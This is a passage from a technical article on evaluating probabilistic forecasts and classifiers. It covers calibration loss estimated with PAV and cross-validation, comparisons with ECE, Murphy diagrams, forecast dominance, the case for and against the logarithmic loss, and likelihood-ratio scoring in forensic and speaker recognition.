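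| Trinity College Dublin | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 |

The Korean forecasts are almost as well calibrated as the American ones, but they are the worst at distinguishing flare days from quiet ones. The Dublin forecasts have the highest loss, mainly because of their scale. After correction, their loss would be about 0.16, compared with about 0.18 for the Korean forecasts. On this loss, the Korean forecasts are better than Dublin's as issued, but Dublin's are better for someone who can recalibrate them.

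The Korean forecasts also gave a probability of 0 to at least one flare that happened, so their logarithmic loss is infinite. Only the miscalibration term is infinite, and their discrimination under the logarithmic loss is 0.085.

### The fit flatters the corrected forecasts

The main objection to this method is that PAV chooses its corrections after seeing the outcomes, so it corrects for chance as well as for miscalibration. Ferrer and Ramos say the minimum loss it finds probably can't be achieved on any other data. As a result, the corrected forecasts look too good, and the original ones look worse calibrated than they are.

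We can work out the size of this error in a simple case. A calibrated forecaster gives about a 0.8 chance of rain on each of n days, with meaningless digits added so that no two forecasts are equal. Her true calibration loss is practically zero. If the days are independent, the average Brier calibration loss that PAV finds is

(0.16/n) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

With two days, for example, PAV removes the whole loss unless it rains on the day with the lower forecast and stays dry on the day with the higher one.

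| Days | Increasing functions | Any function |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.0144 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.0012 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.16 |

Restricting the corrections to increasing functions therefore makes the error shrink as the record grows, which never happens with unrestricted functions. With a 50-day record, the error under this restriction is still 4.5 times the error from putting all the forecasts in a single bin. It shrinks more slowly when the forecasts range widely and the chance of rain rises with them, because PAV then forms more groups.

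The usual remedy is to learn the correction from some cases and measure the loss on others. In *cross-validation*, the evaluator divides the record into parts and corrects each part using a function learned from the rest. Suppose she leaves out one day at a time from the 100-day record. For a rainy day with a forecast of 0.8, the other 49 days with that forecast include 29 rainy ones, so the correction is 29/49, or 0.592. For a dry day it is 30/49, or 0.612. Leaving out a day moves its correction slightly away from that day's outcome, so the average loss after correction is 0.2499 instead of 0.24. The calibration loss is therefore 0.030, compared with 0.040 when she fits and tests on the same days. Ferro and Fricker's bias correction gave 0.035, about halfway between these.

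The two methods err in opposite directions. On new cases from the same source, a learned correction g does worse than the ideal correction r by E[D(r,g(q))], so the held-out estimate is too low by that amount on average. When the evaluator fits and tests on the same cases, the fitted correction does at least as well on them as r, provided r is in the permitted set, so that estimate is on average too high or, at best, correct. Reporting both estimates gives a rough range for the calibration loss, although either can also be off by chance.

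With a few hundred cases, the held-out figure seems closer to Brümmer's own standard than the figure from PAV on the full record, even if he only wants to document how the recognizer did on the given data. His standard was a correction that the developers could reasonably have submitted, and they couldn't have known about chance patterns in the test data.

### Comparing calibration loss with other measures

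In the final version of their paper, published in 2025, Ferrer and Ramos argue that calibration loss is better than two established measures. They prefer the held-out version of this loss and let the tester choose any recalibration method that suits the task.

An alternative measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average absolute gap across bins, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. The ECE of the 100-day forecaster is 0.2. Since no proper loss has the absolute gap as its divergence, this 0.2 isn't part of her Brier loss or of any other proper loss. When there are more than two classes, the usual version checks only the probability of the class the system chose, so it can miss errors in all the other probabilities.

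The other competing measure is the *expected score divergence*, the average of D(r,q) when the tester estimates r with a learned correction. It is the calibration term of the split that uses a chosen reference distribution. In that split, a poor reference also distorts the total loss.

In their 2024 preprint, Ferrer and Ramos measured how far off the total could be. They simulated two classes, with 80 percent of cases in one of them, and distorted a perfectly calibrated system in known ways. For a system that assumed the wrong base rate, they estimated r with *temperature scaling*, which multiplies the log-probabilities by a single number and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This can make forecasts more or less extreme but can't correct a base rate. With 20,000 cases, the resulting total was 28 percent below the actual logarithmic loss. For an overconfident system, estimating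 r with bins gave a total more than twice the actual loss. A method that could rescale the log-probabilities and shift them towards one class gave the right total to within about 1 percent.

Calibration loss avoids this problem because both of its terms use the actual outcomes. But it can still be misleading if the correction is poor. In a simulation with 400 cases, binning with cross-validation made perfectly calibrated forecasts worse, so their calibration loss was negative. Binning fitted to the test cases indicated a calibration problem that didn't exist. The method with a scale and a shift gave good results either way, partly because it fits so few numbers.

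Ferrer and Ramos then used this method with cross-validation on real speech, text and image tasks. The table shows some of their results. Each loss is the logarithmic loss divided by the loss from always predicting the base rate, so a value above 1 is worse than predicting the base rate. The ECE is calculated for the chosen class and given in percentage points.

| Task and system | Loss before | Loss after | Calibration loss (% of loss before) | ECE before |
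|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative text, GPT-2 | 1.073 | 0.404 | 62.4 | 34.4 |
| Same speaker or not, SITW recordings | 0.189 | 0.158 | 16.7 | 0.2 |
| Same speaker or not, FVCAUS recordings | 1.966 | 0.008 | 99.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 kinds of picture, ResNet-20 | 0.122 | 0.101 | 17.2 | 3.9 |
| 10 kinds of picture, RepVGG | 0.092 | 0.074 | 19.9 | 3.2 |
| 100 kinds of picture, RepVGG | 0.200 | 0.198 | 0.8 | 5.6 |

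The FVCAUS result is the most striking. Before recalibration, the system's loss was nearly twice that of always stating the base rate, but after recalibration the system was almost perfect. Its ECE of 1.8 barely reflects this. Only about 2 percent of the 114,072 comparisons belong to the rarer class, so always stating the base rate gives a logarithmic loss of only about 0.1, and an average gap of a couple of points can conceal a serious problem.

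The last row is less favourable to Ferrer and Ramos's measure. They suggest that the ECE exaggerates a small problem there because it ignores the other 99 probabilities, but they also admit that their correction may not have been flexible enough. The ECE was still 5.0 after recalibration, so the correction missed most of what the ECE measured.

Held-out fitting also made already corrected forecasts slightly worse in every task. Recalibrating them a second time gave a calibration loss between −0.1 and −2.3 percent of the total loss, where a negative value means that recalibration increased the loss.

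Ferrer and Ramos also ran PAV on the full test set for the two-class tasks. On the SITW recordings, with over 700,000 comparisons, PAV put the calibration loss at 18 percent of the total, close to the held-out 16.7 percent. They also tested a network that had to pick out one kind of picture, which made up only about 100 of the 10,000 pictures. PAV gave 21 percent and the held-out method gave 7 percent. They say the difference could come from PAV fitting chance patterns, from a correction that is too simple, or from too few examples of the rare class. With so few examples, a tester can say that the network is somewhat miscalibrated but not by how much.

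### Why calibration shouldn't rank systems

Ferrer and Ramos argue that developers should use calibration measures only to decide whether a system needs recalibrating, and that testers shouldn't use them to compare systems or to decide whether one is safe for high-stakes use.

In the table, the corrected ResNet-20 has a loss of 0.101. RepVGG has a lower loss of 0.092 without any correction, although a fifth of that is calibration loss. Someone who insisted on good calibration would therefore choose ResNet-20 and get worse probabilities. RepVGG also did better on all three decision problems that Ferrer and Ramos tried, including one that allowed the system to decline to answer.

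Ferrer and Ramos argue against people who say that miscalibrated probabilities are hard to rely on. They think a user should care about the quality of the resulting decisions, which the total loss measures. They also see no reason to tolerate miscalibration, since a developer can usually fix it with little effort, but they would still judge the fix by the total loss. Their argument is convincing for users whose losses from bad decisions match the loss used in the test. Calibration loss still matters, though, when comparing systems that can be changed. Someone choosing between the Korean and Dublin flare forecasts needs to know how much of each loss is easy to remove, although the final choice should depend on the loss that remains.

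### Direct estimates and what followed

Another way to measure calibration is to estimate r near each forecast and compute the divergence directly. Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues (2024) do this without bins in *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors*. They estimate r by averaging the outcomes of all the cases, giving more weight to those with similar forecasts, and then put the estimate into the divergence of the chosen loss. The method works for any number of classes and any proper loss with a smooth entropy. They prove that its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and its bias in proportion to 1/n.

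They used it to compare two recalibration methods on six image networks. Temperature scaling was better for the logarithmic calibration loss, and *isotonic regression*, which fits increasing functions as PAV does, was better for the Brier calibration loss. For one network on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling lowered the logarithmic loss by 42 percent and the Brier loss by 32 percent, while isotonic regression lowered them by 24 and 38 percent. With 100 classes, isotonic regression lowered the Brier calibration loss for all six networks but increased the logarithmic one for five of them, by 12 to 26 percent.

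This is consistent with the theorem that PAV is best for every proper loss, because the theorem covers only two outcomes and only the data used for the fit. PAV often gives probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 at the ends of the scale, as it did for three of the five days. On new data, one wrong forecast of 0 or 1 has an infinite logarithmic loss but a Brier loss of only 1, which may explain why isotonic regression did worse on the logarithmic measure.

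Popordanoska and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general correction for the remaining bias. The method also compares every forecast with every other, so it needs a hundred times as much computation for ten times as many cases.

Later work has returned to differences in loss. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) shows that common estimators, including the ECE, can be highly misleading about how much a recalibration has helped. It proposes a simpler check that applies when the recalibration never turns two different forecasts into the same one. Such a recalibration can't change the refinement loss, so any fall in the total loss is a fall in the calibration loss. The tester can measure that fall without estimating r, but doesn't learn how much miscalibration remains.

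In *V-ECE*, Berta and colleagues also learn a recalibration, but they measure how much it improves the loss on held-out cases instead of how far it moves the forecasts it was fitted to. They extend this approach to the absolute gap that the ECE tries to measure, using a loss that depends on the original forecast. To picture this, suppose anyone may bet one unit for or against rain at the price q. If it rains on a fraction r of such days, the better side gains |r − q| a day on average. When the 100-day forecaster says 0.8, betting against rain gains 0.8 on 40 percent of days and loses 0.2 on the rest, for an average gain of 0.2. An evaluator can use some cases to learn which side to take and add up the winnings on others.

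### Refining first and calibrating afterwards

Developers can also use the split while training a classifier. Training usually consists of many passes through the same data, called epochs. In *early stopping*, the developer measures the loss on separate validation cases after each epoch and keeps the version with the lowest loss.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) that this picks the wrong version, because the calibration and refinement losses reach their lowest points at different times. They found this in various models, including an image network trained on CIFAR-10. The version with the lowest total loss was a compromise that minimized neither part.

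Suppose the validation losses are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Epoch | Refinement loss | Calibration loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.52 |

Ordinary early stopping keeps the version from epoch 20. Recalibration could lower its loss to 0.45 at best. The version from epoch 40 looks worse before recalibration, but recalibration could lower its loss to 0.40.

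Berta and colleagues propose fitting temperature scaling after every epoch and keeping the version of the network with the lowest loss after scaling. The developer then calibrates that version in the usual way. Temperature scaling fits only one number, so it is fast and rarely overfits, and it doesn't change which class the network rates most likely. Berta and colleagues report that this method gave a lower loss on test data across several kinds of network and data. They credit Ranjan and colleagues with observing similar gains in 2024, for image networks and for language models trained to follow instructions, but without explaining them in terms of refinement.

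They also prove that, in logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients, the penalty strength that minimizes the calibration loss can differ from the one that minimizes the refinement loss. When they do differ, a developer who chooses the penalty by total loss gets a worse result than one who chooses it by refinement loss and recalibrates afterwards.

This method, like the evaluator's, depends on which corrections are permitted. Berta and colleagues define the refinement loss as the lowest loss after any correction, but in practice they permit only temperature scaling. If a network's predictions reflect the wrong base rate, for example, temperature scaling can't fix them, and the developer will count the resulting loss as refinement loss. She might then reject a version that would have been the best after a more flexible correction. But a more flexible correction has more parameters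 to fit, so it needs more validation cases to avoid fitting chance patterns.

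## How the choice of scoring loss changes the verdict

Ferrer and Ramos advise testers to rank systems by total loss, but testers must still choose which loss to use. Over the 100 days, the forecaster did worse than the base rate on the Brier and logarithmic losses but better on the zero-one loss. We can explain the conflict by asking who would have been better off using her forecasts than the base rate.

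### Users and their thresholds

Someone deciding whether to prepare for rain can make two kinds of mistake: a miss, when it rains and she hasn't prepared, and a false alarm, when she prepares and it stays dry. How bad each mistake is for her determines a *decision threshold* t, and she prepares when the stated probability is at least t. Brümmer puts all such users on a common scale by assigning a loss of 1/t to a miss and 1/(1 − t) to a false alarm. If she believes the probability of rain is q, her expected loss is (1 − q)/(1 − t) when she prepares and q/t when she doesn't. The two are equal when q = t, so t is the threshold.

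The umbrella user from earlier had a threshold of 0.25. On this scale, a miss costs her 4 and a false alarm 1.33, the same three-to-one ratio as in her adjusted costs.

Now suppose that one forecast serves many users with different thresholds. If it rains after a forecast of q, the users with thresholds above q have missed it. If it stays dry, those with thresholds up to q have had a false alarm. With one user at every threshold between 0 and 1, the total costs are

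rain: ∫ from q to 1 of (1/t) dt = −ln q,

dry: ∫ from 0 to q of 1/(1 − t) dt = −ln(1 − q).

This is the logarithmic loss. To get the Brier loss, we give the users at threshold t a weight of 2t(1 − t):

rain: ∫ from q to 1 of 2(1 − t) dt = (1 − q)²,

dry: ∫ from 0 to q of 2t dt = q².

Apart from technical conditions and terms that depend only on the outcome, every proper loss for a yes/no event is a weighted sum of threshold costs. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, trace this kind of representation back to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966. The weight at threshold t is t(1 − t) times the curvature of the entropy there. The zero-one loss puts all the weight on users with a threshold of one half. For the boosting loss, the weight is 1/(4√(t(1 − t))), which is 0.5 at a threshold of one half and 2.5 at 0.01.

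So each entropy is the loss that a particular population of users still expects, and information is the amount by which they expect that loss to fall. The divergence D(p,q) comes only from users with thresholds between p and q, since everyone else would make the same decision under either probability.

The logarithmic loss weights all users equally on Brümmer's scale of penalties, but not on the scale Ehm and colleagues use. They set the penalty at 1 − t for a miss and t for a false alarm, so the two always add up to 1. On their scale the Brier loss has the same weight at every threshold, while the logarithmic loss has a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which grows without limit as t approaches 0 or 1. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) accordingly describes the Brier loss as weighting all thresholds equally. On Brümmer's scale, a user with a threshold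 of 0.01 loses 100 from a miss and a user with a threshold of 0.5 loses 2, compared with 0.99 and 0.5 on the other scale. We can't call either loss neutral unless we can say how much is at stake for each user.

### The 100 days, user by user

The forecaster said 0.8 on 50 days, 30 of them rainy, and 0.2 on 50 days, 20 of them rainy. Her rival always said 0.5. These are the mistakes that users would have made by following each of them:

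| User's threshold | Following her | Following the base rate | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 50 false alarms | 50 false alarms | Tie |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 20 misses, 20 false alarms | 50 false alarms | Base rate |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 20 misses, 20 false alarms | 50 false alarms | Forecaster |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 20 misses, 20 false alarms | 50 misses | Forecaster |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 20 misses, 20 false alarms | 50 misses | Base rate |
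| Above 0.8 | 50 misses | 50 misses | Tie |

If a user with a threshold t between 0.2 and 0.5 follows the forecaster instead of the base rate, she avoids 30 false alarms but has 20 misses. Avoiding the false alarms reduces her loss by 30/(1 − t), and the misses increase it by 20/t, so she gains only if t is above 0.4. By the same reasoning, a user with a threshold above 0.5 gains only if t is below 0.6.

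The forecaster is therefore worth following for users with thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6. Her exaggeration leads users with thresholds between 0.2 and 0.4, or between 0.6 and 0.8, to the wrong decision. The umbrella user, for example, left her umbrella at home on the 50 days with a forecast of 0.2 and got wet on 20 of them. With her original costs, she lost 1.30 a day, compared with 1.00 if she had always carried it.

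We can now add up the differences with the weights for each loss:

| Users' thresholds | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | −0.010 | −0.020 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.8 | +0.040 | +0.105 |
| All | +0.030 | +0.085 |

The totals measure how much worse she did than the base rate. The zero-one loss counts only users with a threshold of one half, which is in the range where she helps.

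The first row is minus the resolution we found earlier, and the second is the calibration loss. To see why, suppose a listener corrects her forecasts by reading 0.8 as 0.6 and 0.2 as 0.4. If his threshold is between 0.4 and 0.6, he acts as he would have without the correction. With any other threshold, he acts as if he had heard only the base rate. So the correction keeps all the gains and removes all the harm.

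### Murphy diagrams

Ehm and colleagues proposed plotting the average cost against the threshold t, with one curve for each forecaster, and called the plot a *Murphy diagram* after the meteorologist Allan Murphy. According to Dimitriadis and colleagues, Hernández-Orallo and others had proposed the same plot in 2011 as the "Brier curve". Dimitriadis and colleagues set the cost of a miss at 2(1 − t) and the cost of a false alarm at 2t. With these costs, the area under the curve is the Brier loss, and the curve's height at t = 1/2 is the error rate.

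For the 100 days, the base rate's curve is a triangle that rises from 0 to a peak of 0.5 in the middle and falls back to 0. The forecaster's curve follows the sides of the triangle at both ends but is flat at 0.4 between 0.2 and 0.8. Here are some of the heights, including those for the corrected forecasts of 0.6 and 0.4:

| Threshold | Forecaster | Always 0.5 | Corrected forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
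| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The forecaster's curve crosses the base rate's triangle at 0.4 and 0.6, so some proper losses rank her above the base rate and others below it. The curve for the corrected forecasts is never above either of the others, so the corrected forecasts do at least as well on every proper loss. Ehm and colleagues say that one forecast *dominates* another in this case.

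With real data, curves can also cross by chance, especially where few forecasts are near the threshold. So Ehm and colleagues added 95 percent confidence bands to the difference between the curves when they compared two methods of forecasting wind speed at a wind farm. Their theory also covers forecasts of averages and quantiles. For an average, the user is an investor who pays a fixed price for an uncertain return. With more than two possible outcomes, users' costs no longer reduce to one number, so a single curve can't show them all.

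A Murphy diagram assumes that users take the forecast at face value and set the threshold by their costs. In *Threshold Choice Methods*, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018) show how much this assumption matters by comparing two classifiers, with every ratio of costs equally likely on a scale like that of Ehm and colleagues.

| How users set the threshold | Expected cost, model A | Expected cost, model B |
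|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| By their costs | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| To flag a share of cases that depends on their costs | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Model B has the lower Brier loss and is better for users who believe the probabilities. But model A ranks the cases better, and users who rely only on its ranking have the lowest cost in the table. A proper loss measures the value of the probabilities as stated, so it can be a poor guide for people who use only the ranking.

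### When every proper loss agrees

Suppose two forecasters are calibrated, and we could produce the second one's forecasts from the first one's by discarding information or adding noise. Then the first is at least as good on every proper loss. The case of discarding information, as when we merged the four types of evening into pairs, is the data processing inequality.

Noise works in the same way. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives a 0.8 chance of rain on half of all days and 0.2 on the rest. An assistant swaps the two forecasts on a randomly chosen third of the days. It rains on 60 percent of the days he marks 0.8, since (2/3) × 0.8 + (1/3) × 0.2 = 0.6, and on 40 percent of the days he marks 0.2. If he changes these forecasts to 0.6 and 0.4, he is calibrated too, but nobody should prefer his forecasts to the originals.

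DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, call the first forecaster "at least as refined" as the second if such a random procedure exists. They show that, for calibrated forecasters, being at least as refined is the same as Blackwell's sufficiency. By the theorem of Blackwell, Sherman and Stein, such a procedure exists whenever one calibrated forecaster dominates another.

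We can check for it without finding the procedure. Relative to never preparing, a user with threshold t who hears a calibrated forecast q expects to save q − t if q is above t, and nothing otherwise (on the scale where the costs are 1 − t and t). So we average the larger of q − t and 0 for each forecaster and compare the averages at every t. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) uses this test, and points out that if the inequalities go one way at some thresholds and the other way elsewhere, neither forecaster is more informative for everyone. For the forecaster with 0.8 and 0.2 and the assistant with 0.6 and 0.4, the averages are:

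| Threshold | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0 |

*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) summarizes this kind of comparison in one number, the *informativeness gap*. The paper proves that, for perfectly calibrated predictors A and B, the gap of A relative to B is zero exactly when A is at least as good as B for every decision problem.

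Roughly, the better of two calibrated forecasters is the one whose forecasts are more spread out towards 0 and 1. This rule can fail without calibration. The 100-day forecaster's 0.8 and 0.2 are more spread out than the corrected 0.6 and 0.4, but they are worse. Krüger and Ziegel (2018), in *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance*, extend the result to forecasts of any average and similarly warn that adding random errors to a good forecast makes it more variable and less accurate.

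One forecaster can dominate another without knowing everything the other knows. In one of Krüger and Ziegel's examples, the quantity to forecast is the sum of four independent amounts with the same distribution and a mean of zero. One forecaster knows the first two amounts and the other knows only the third. The forecaster who knows two dominates, but a listener who heard both forecasts would do better still. DeGroot and Fienberg give a stricter condition for when we can ignore the second forecaster: the first must be sufficient for the pair of forecasts together.

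Choosing at random each day which of two calibrated forecasters to follow produces a calibrated mixture. This mixture never dominates either forecaster unless one already dominated the other.

Even an uncalibrated forecast is at least as good as another on every proper loss if it always lies between the other forecast and the correct probability. If the 100-day forecaster had said 0.7 and 0.3, she would still have been exaggerating, but her Brier and logarithmic losses would have been lower, her zero-one loss would have been the same, and no other proper loss would have been higher.

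### A pair that divides the losses

These comparisons leave many pairs of forecasters unranked. The earlier radar and the calibrated forecaster who says 0.8 and 0.2 are an example. Suppose the radar, which forecasts 1, 0 or 0.5, settles the question of rain on only 30 percent of days instead of 40. The Brier and logarithmic losses then disagree:

| Expected loss | Radar | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|
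| Brier | 0.175 | 0.160 |
| Logarithmic | 0.485 | 0.500 |
| Zero-one | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The radar and the forecaster are both calibrated, so overconfidence can't explain why the logarithmic and Brier losses rank them differently. The radar is better for users with thresholds below 2/7 or above 5/7, who need strong evidence to change what they would otherwise do, and the forecaster is better for users in between. The logarithmic loss gives more weight to extreme thresholds than the Brier loss does, so it ranks the radar first.

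The same thing happened with the solar flare forecasts, which weren't all calibrated. The Korean forecasts did better than Dublin's on the Brier loss and had a slightly lower error rate, but their logarithmic loss was infinite, while Dublin's was 0.587. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that Dublin's forecasts had the lower loss for thresholds up to about 0.30, and the Korean ones for thresholds above 0.50. Someone whose precautions are cheap enough to take even when a flare is unlikely would therefore do better with Dublin's. The American forecasts dominated the Korean ones, so the choice of loss doesn't change which of those two is better.

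A guarantee proved for one loss may fail for another. Foster and Hart's *calibeating* methods are designed to beat a rival's Brier loss by at least the rival's calibration loss. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) gives a counterexample in which a forecaster achieves this for the Brier loss but not for every proper loss. However, a forecaster who is calibrated by the Brier measure is also calibrated by the measures for the other proper losses.

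### Arguments for the logarithmic loss

If no loss suits everyone, is there a sensible default? The logarithmic loss has three properties that make it a natural candidate.

The first is locality, which essentially only the logarithmic loss has when there are more than two outcomes. One practical benefit is that the loss doesn't depend on how finely we divide the outcomes that didn't happen. In the football example, the person who gave Brazil a 0.5 probability of winning had a Brier loss of 0.19. If draws and defeats had been combined into "not a win", that loss would have been 0.25. The logarithmic loss is 0.693 in both cases.

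The logarithmic loss is also additive. The probability of rain on both Monday and Tuesday is the probability of rain on Monday times the probability of rain on Tuesday given rain on Monday. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, scoring the two days together gives the same total as scoring Monday's forecast and then Tuesday's forecast given Monday's outcome. *Additive Scoring Rules for Discrete Sample Spaces* proves that no other loss is additive in this strong sense, and shows that under some common losses the ranking of forecasters can depend on whether we score their forecasts separately or jointly.

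In an example for the Brier loss, Ann gives a 0.5 chance of rain on each of two days. Bob gives a chance of 1 for the first day and 0.3 for the second. Both regard the days as independent, and it rains on both days.

| Method of scoring | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, each day separately | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Brier, the four possible two-day outcomes | 0.375 | 0.49 |
| Logarithmic, by either method | 1.386 | 1.204 |

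For the same forecasts and the same weather, Bob wins narrowly if we add the two daily Brier losses and loses clearly if we score the pair of days as one event.

The third property is that a small logarithmic divergence guarantees a small divergence under many other losses. For yes/no events, it is at least twice the Brier divergence. To see why, recall that the divergence adds up the curvature of the entropy between p and q, with more weight further from p:

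D(p,q) = ∫ from p to q of (t − p) × (curvature at t) dt.

The Brier curvature is always 2. The logarithmic curvature, 1/(t(1 − t)), is never less than 4, so the integral that gives the divergence is at least twice as large for the logarithmic loss. When the forecaster said 0.8 and the frequency was 0.6, the logarithmic divergence was 0.105 and the Brier divergence was 0.04, a ratio of about 2.6.

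Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, prove a general version for yes/no events. It covers every strictly proper loss that is smooth, convex in the forecast and zero when the forecast is certain and correct, subject to a technical condition at the ends of the probability scale. The divergence of any such loss is at most a constant times the logarithmic divergence, and the constant depends on the curvature of the loss's entropy at one half. They conclude that someone who doesn't know which loss will matter should minimize the logarithmic loss.

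The zero-one loss isn't smooth, but a weaker bound holds for it. The square of its divergence is at most twice the logarithmic divergence. If a forecast has a logarithmic divergence of 0.01, a zero-one user expects to lose at most 0.14 by following it.

The bound doesn't work in reverse. If the probability of rain is 0.01 and a forecaster says 0, the Brier divergence is 0.0001 and the logarithmic one is infinite. The bound can also fail when the loss isn't convex. The boosting loss isn't convex for forecasts above 0.75 when it rains, and its divergence can exceed any multiple of the logarithmic one.

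More importantly, Painsky and Wornell's bound doesn't guarantee that the logarithmic loss ranks two forecasts the same way as another loss. If the probability of rain is 0.7, a forecast of 0.49 has a smaller logarithmic divergence than a forecast of 0.9 (0.090 versus 0.154) but a larger Brier divergence (0.044 versus 0.040). The bound is a good reason to train a system with the logarithmic loss when its future users are unknown, but a weaker reason to use that loss to choose between two finished systems.

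### What the logarithmic loss means for a gambler

The logarithmic loss exactly matches the interests of at least one kind of user. Nau, Jose and Winkler (2007), in *Scoring Rules, Entropy, and Imprecise Probabilities*, consider someone who believes p and bets against an opponent whose prices imply q. If her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, her expected gain in utility from betting optimally is the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(p,q). Other utility functions lead to other divergences.

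Suppose a bookmaker prices rain at 0.5 every day, and the gambler divides all her money between rain and dry in proportion to her probabilities. If she trusts the 100-day forecaster, her wealth is multiplied by 1.6 on the 60 days when the forecaster leans the right way and by 0.4 on the other 40, so $1,000 becomes about 21 cents. If she had read 0.8 as 0.6 and 0.2 as 0.4, the factors would have been 1.2 and 0.8, and she would have finished with about $7,500. The logarithm of her wealth changes by an average of −0.085 a day in the first case and 0.020 in the second. Each figure is the average logarithmic loss of the base rate minus that of the forecasts she used.

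### Arguments against it

The logarithmic loss is too harsh for people who, unlike the gambler, can't be ruined by one bad forecast. If she had once bet everything on rain and it had stayed dry, she would have lost all her money, however good her other forecasts were. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella at worst gets wet when the forecast is wrong.

Under the log loss, a forecaster who is certain and wrong even once has an infinite average loss, however many other forecasts are added. This happened with the Korean flare forecasts. The average also can't distinguish a forecaster who made one such error from one who made a hundred. Dimitriadis and colleagues call the infinite loss a value judgment, and cite the economist Reinhard Selten, who found it "unacceptable".

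Extreme thresholds can dominate finite losses too. If it rains after a forecast of 0.001, the logarithmic loss is 6.9. A third of that comes from users with thresholds between 0.001 and 0.01, who would take precautions against a risk of less than one in a hundred. The same users account for less than 2 percent of the Brier loss. Nuclear plant operators may well have thresholds that low, but most people deciding whether to carry an umbrella don't.

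Locality also has a drawback. If the outcomes are temperatures, the logarithmic loss ignores how close a forecast came. A forecaster who put most of her probability one degree away from the temperature that occurred can have the same loss as one who put it twenty degrees away.

*A User-Focused Approach* suggests choosing the weights to suit the people who will use the forecasts. If their thresholds all lie between 0.1 and 0.9, we could keep the logarithmic weights in that range and drop the rest. The greatest possible loss is then ln 9, or about 2.2. But the loss is no longer strictly proper, because forecasts of 0.09 and 0.0001 lead to the same decisions and so get the same loss. To keep it strictly proper, we need to leave some weight, however little, throughout the scale. Choosing weights to suit the users seems best when we know who they are. When we don't, a Murphy diagram at least shows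 which users the choice of loss would favour.

### Scoring likelihood ratios

In speaker recognition and forensic science, the person who assesses the evidence usually doesn't know the prior or how bad each kind of mistake would be. A forensic examiner might compare glass on a suspect's clothes with glass from a broken window. The court has to judge how probable it was, before the comparison, that the glass on the clothes came from the window, and how serious a wrong decision either way would be. The examiner therefore reports only a likelihood ratio L, the probability of the evidence if the glass on the clothes came from the window divided by its probability if that glass came from somewhere else.

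The court multiplies the likelihood ratio L by the prior odds to get the posterior odds. *Deconstructing Cross-Entropy for Probabilistic Binary Classifiers* (Ramos, Franco-Pedroso and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a false conviction is weighted 100 times as heavily as a false acquittal, so the court needs a posterior probability of guilt above about 0.99 to convict. L must then exceed 100 if the prior is one half, and 9,900 if the prior is 0.01.

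For a choice between two actions, changing the prior has the same effect on decisions as changing the penalties for errors. Brümmer gives the example of the speaker recognition tests run by NIST, the US standards institute. For years NIST set the prior for a matching voice at 0.01 and penalized a miss ten times as heavily as a false alarm. That leads to the same decisions as equal penalties with a prior of about 0.09. In 2010 NIST changed to equal penalties with a prior of 0.001, so a system tuned for the old setting could do badly on the new one.

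Brümmer therefore varies the prior and plots the error rate of someone who combines it with the system's likelihood ratios. He compares this with the error rate of someone who ignores the system and always picks the answer with the higher prior. He tried this with an uncalibrated speaker detector on about 100,000 comparisons. The detector was useful only when the log prior odds were above about −2, a prior of about 0.12. At lower priors, users would have made fewer mistakes without it.

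The logarithmic loss summarizes the whole curve. Suppose two recordings have the same speaker, and the system gives a likelihood ratio of L. Let τ be the logarithm of the prior odds, so the prior is 1/(1 + e^(−τ)). A user with equal costs misses the match when τ is below −ln L. Adding up the misses over all such τ, weighted by the prior, gives

∫ from −∞ to −ln L of 1/(1 + e^(−τ)) dτ = ln(1 + 1/L).

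This is the logarithmic loss of L/(1 + L), the user's posterior when the prior is one half. The same calculation works for different speakers, so the average logarithmic loss at that prior is, up to a constant factor, the total area under the curve of error rates.

Ramos and colleagues plot the logarithmic loss itself against the prior. If there are N₁ comparisons with the same source and N₂ with different sources, and O = π/(1 − π) is the prior odds, their *empirical cross-entropy* is

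(π/N₁) × (sum of log₂(1 + 1/(L·O)) over the same-source cases) + ((1 − π)/N₂) × (sum of log₂(1 + L·O) over the different-source cases).

They draw two more curves for comparison. One is for a system that always reports a likelihood ratio of 1, so its loss is the prior entropy. The other is for the system being evaluated, after the best increasing correction, found with the PAV algorithm. At each prior, the gap between the evaluated system's original curve and its PAV curve is its calibration loss.

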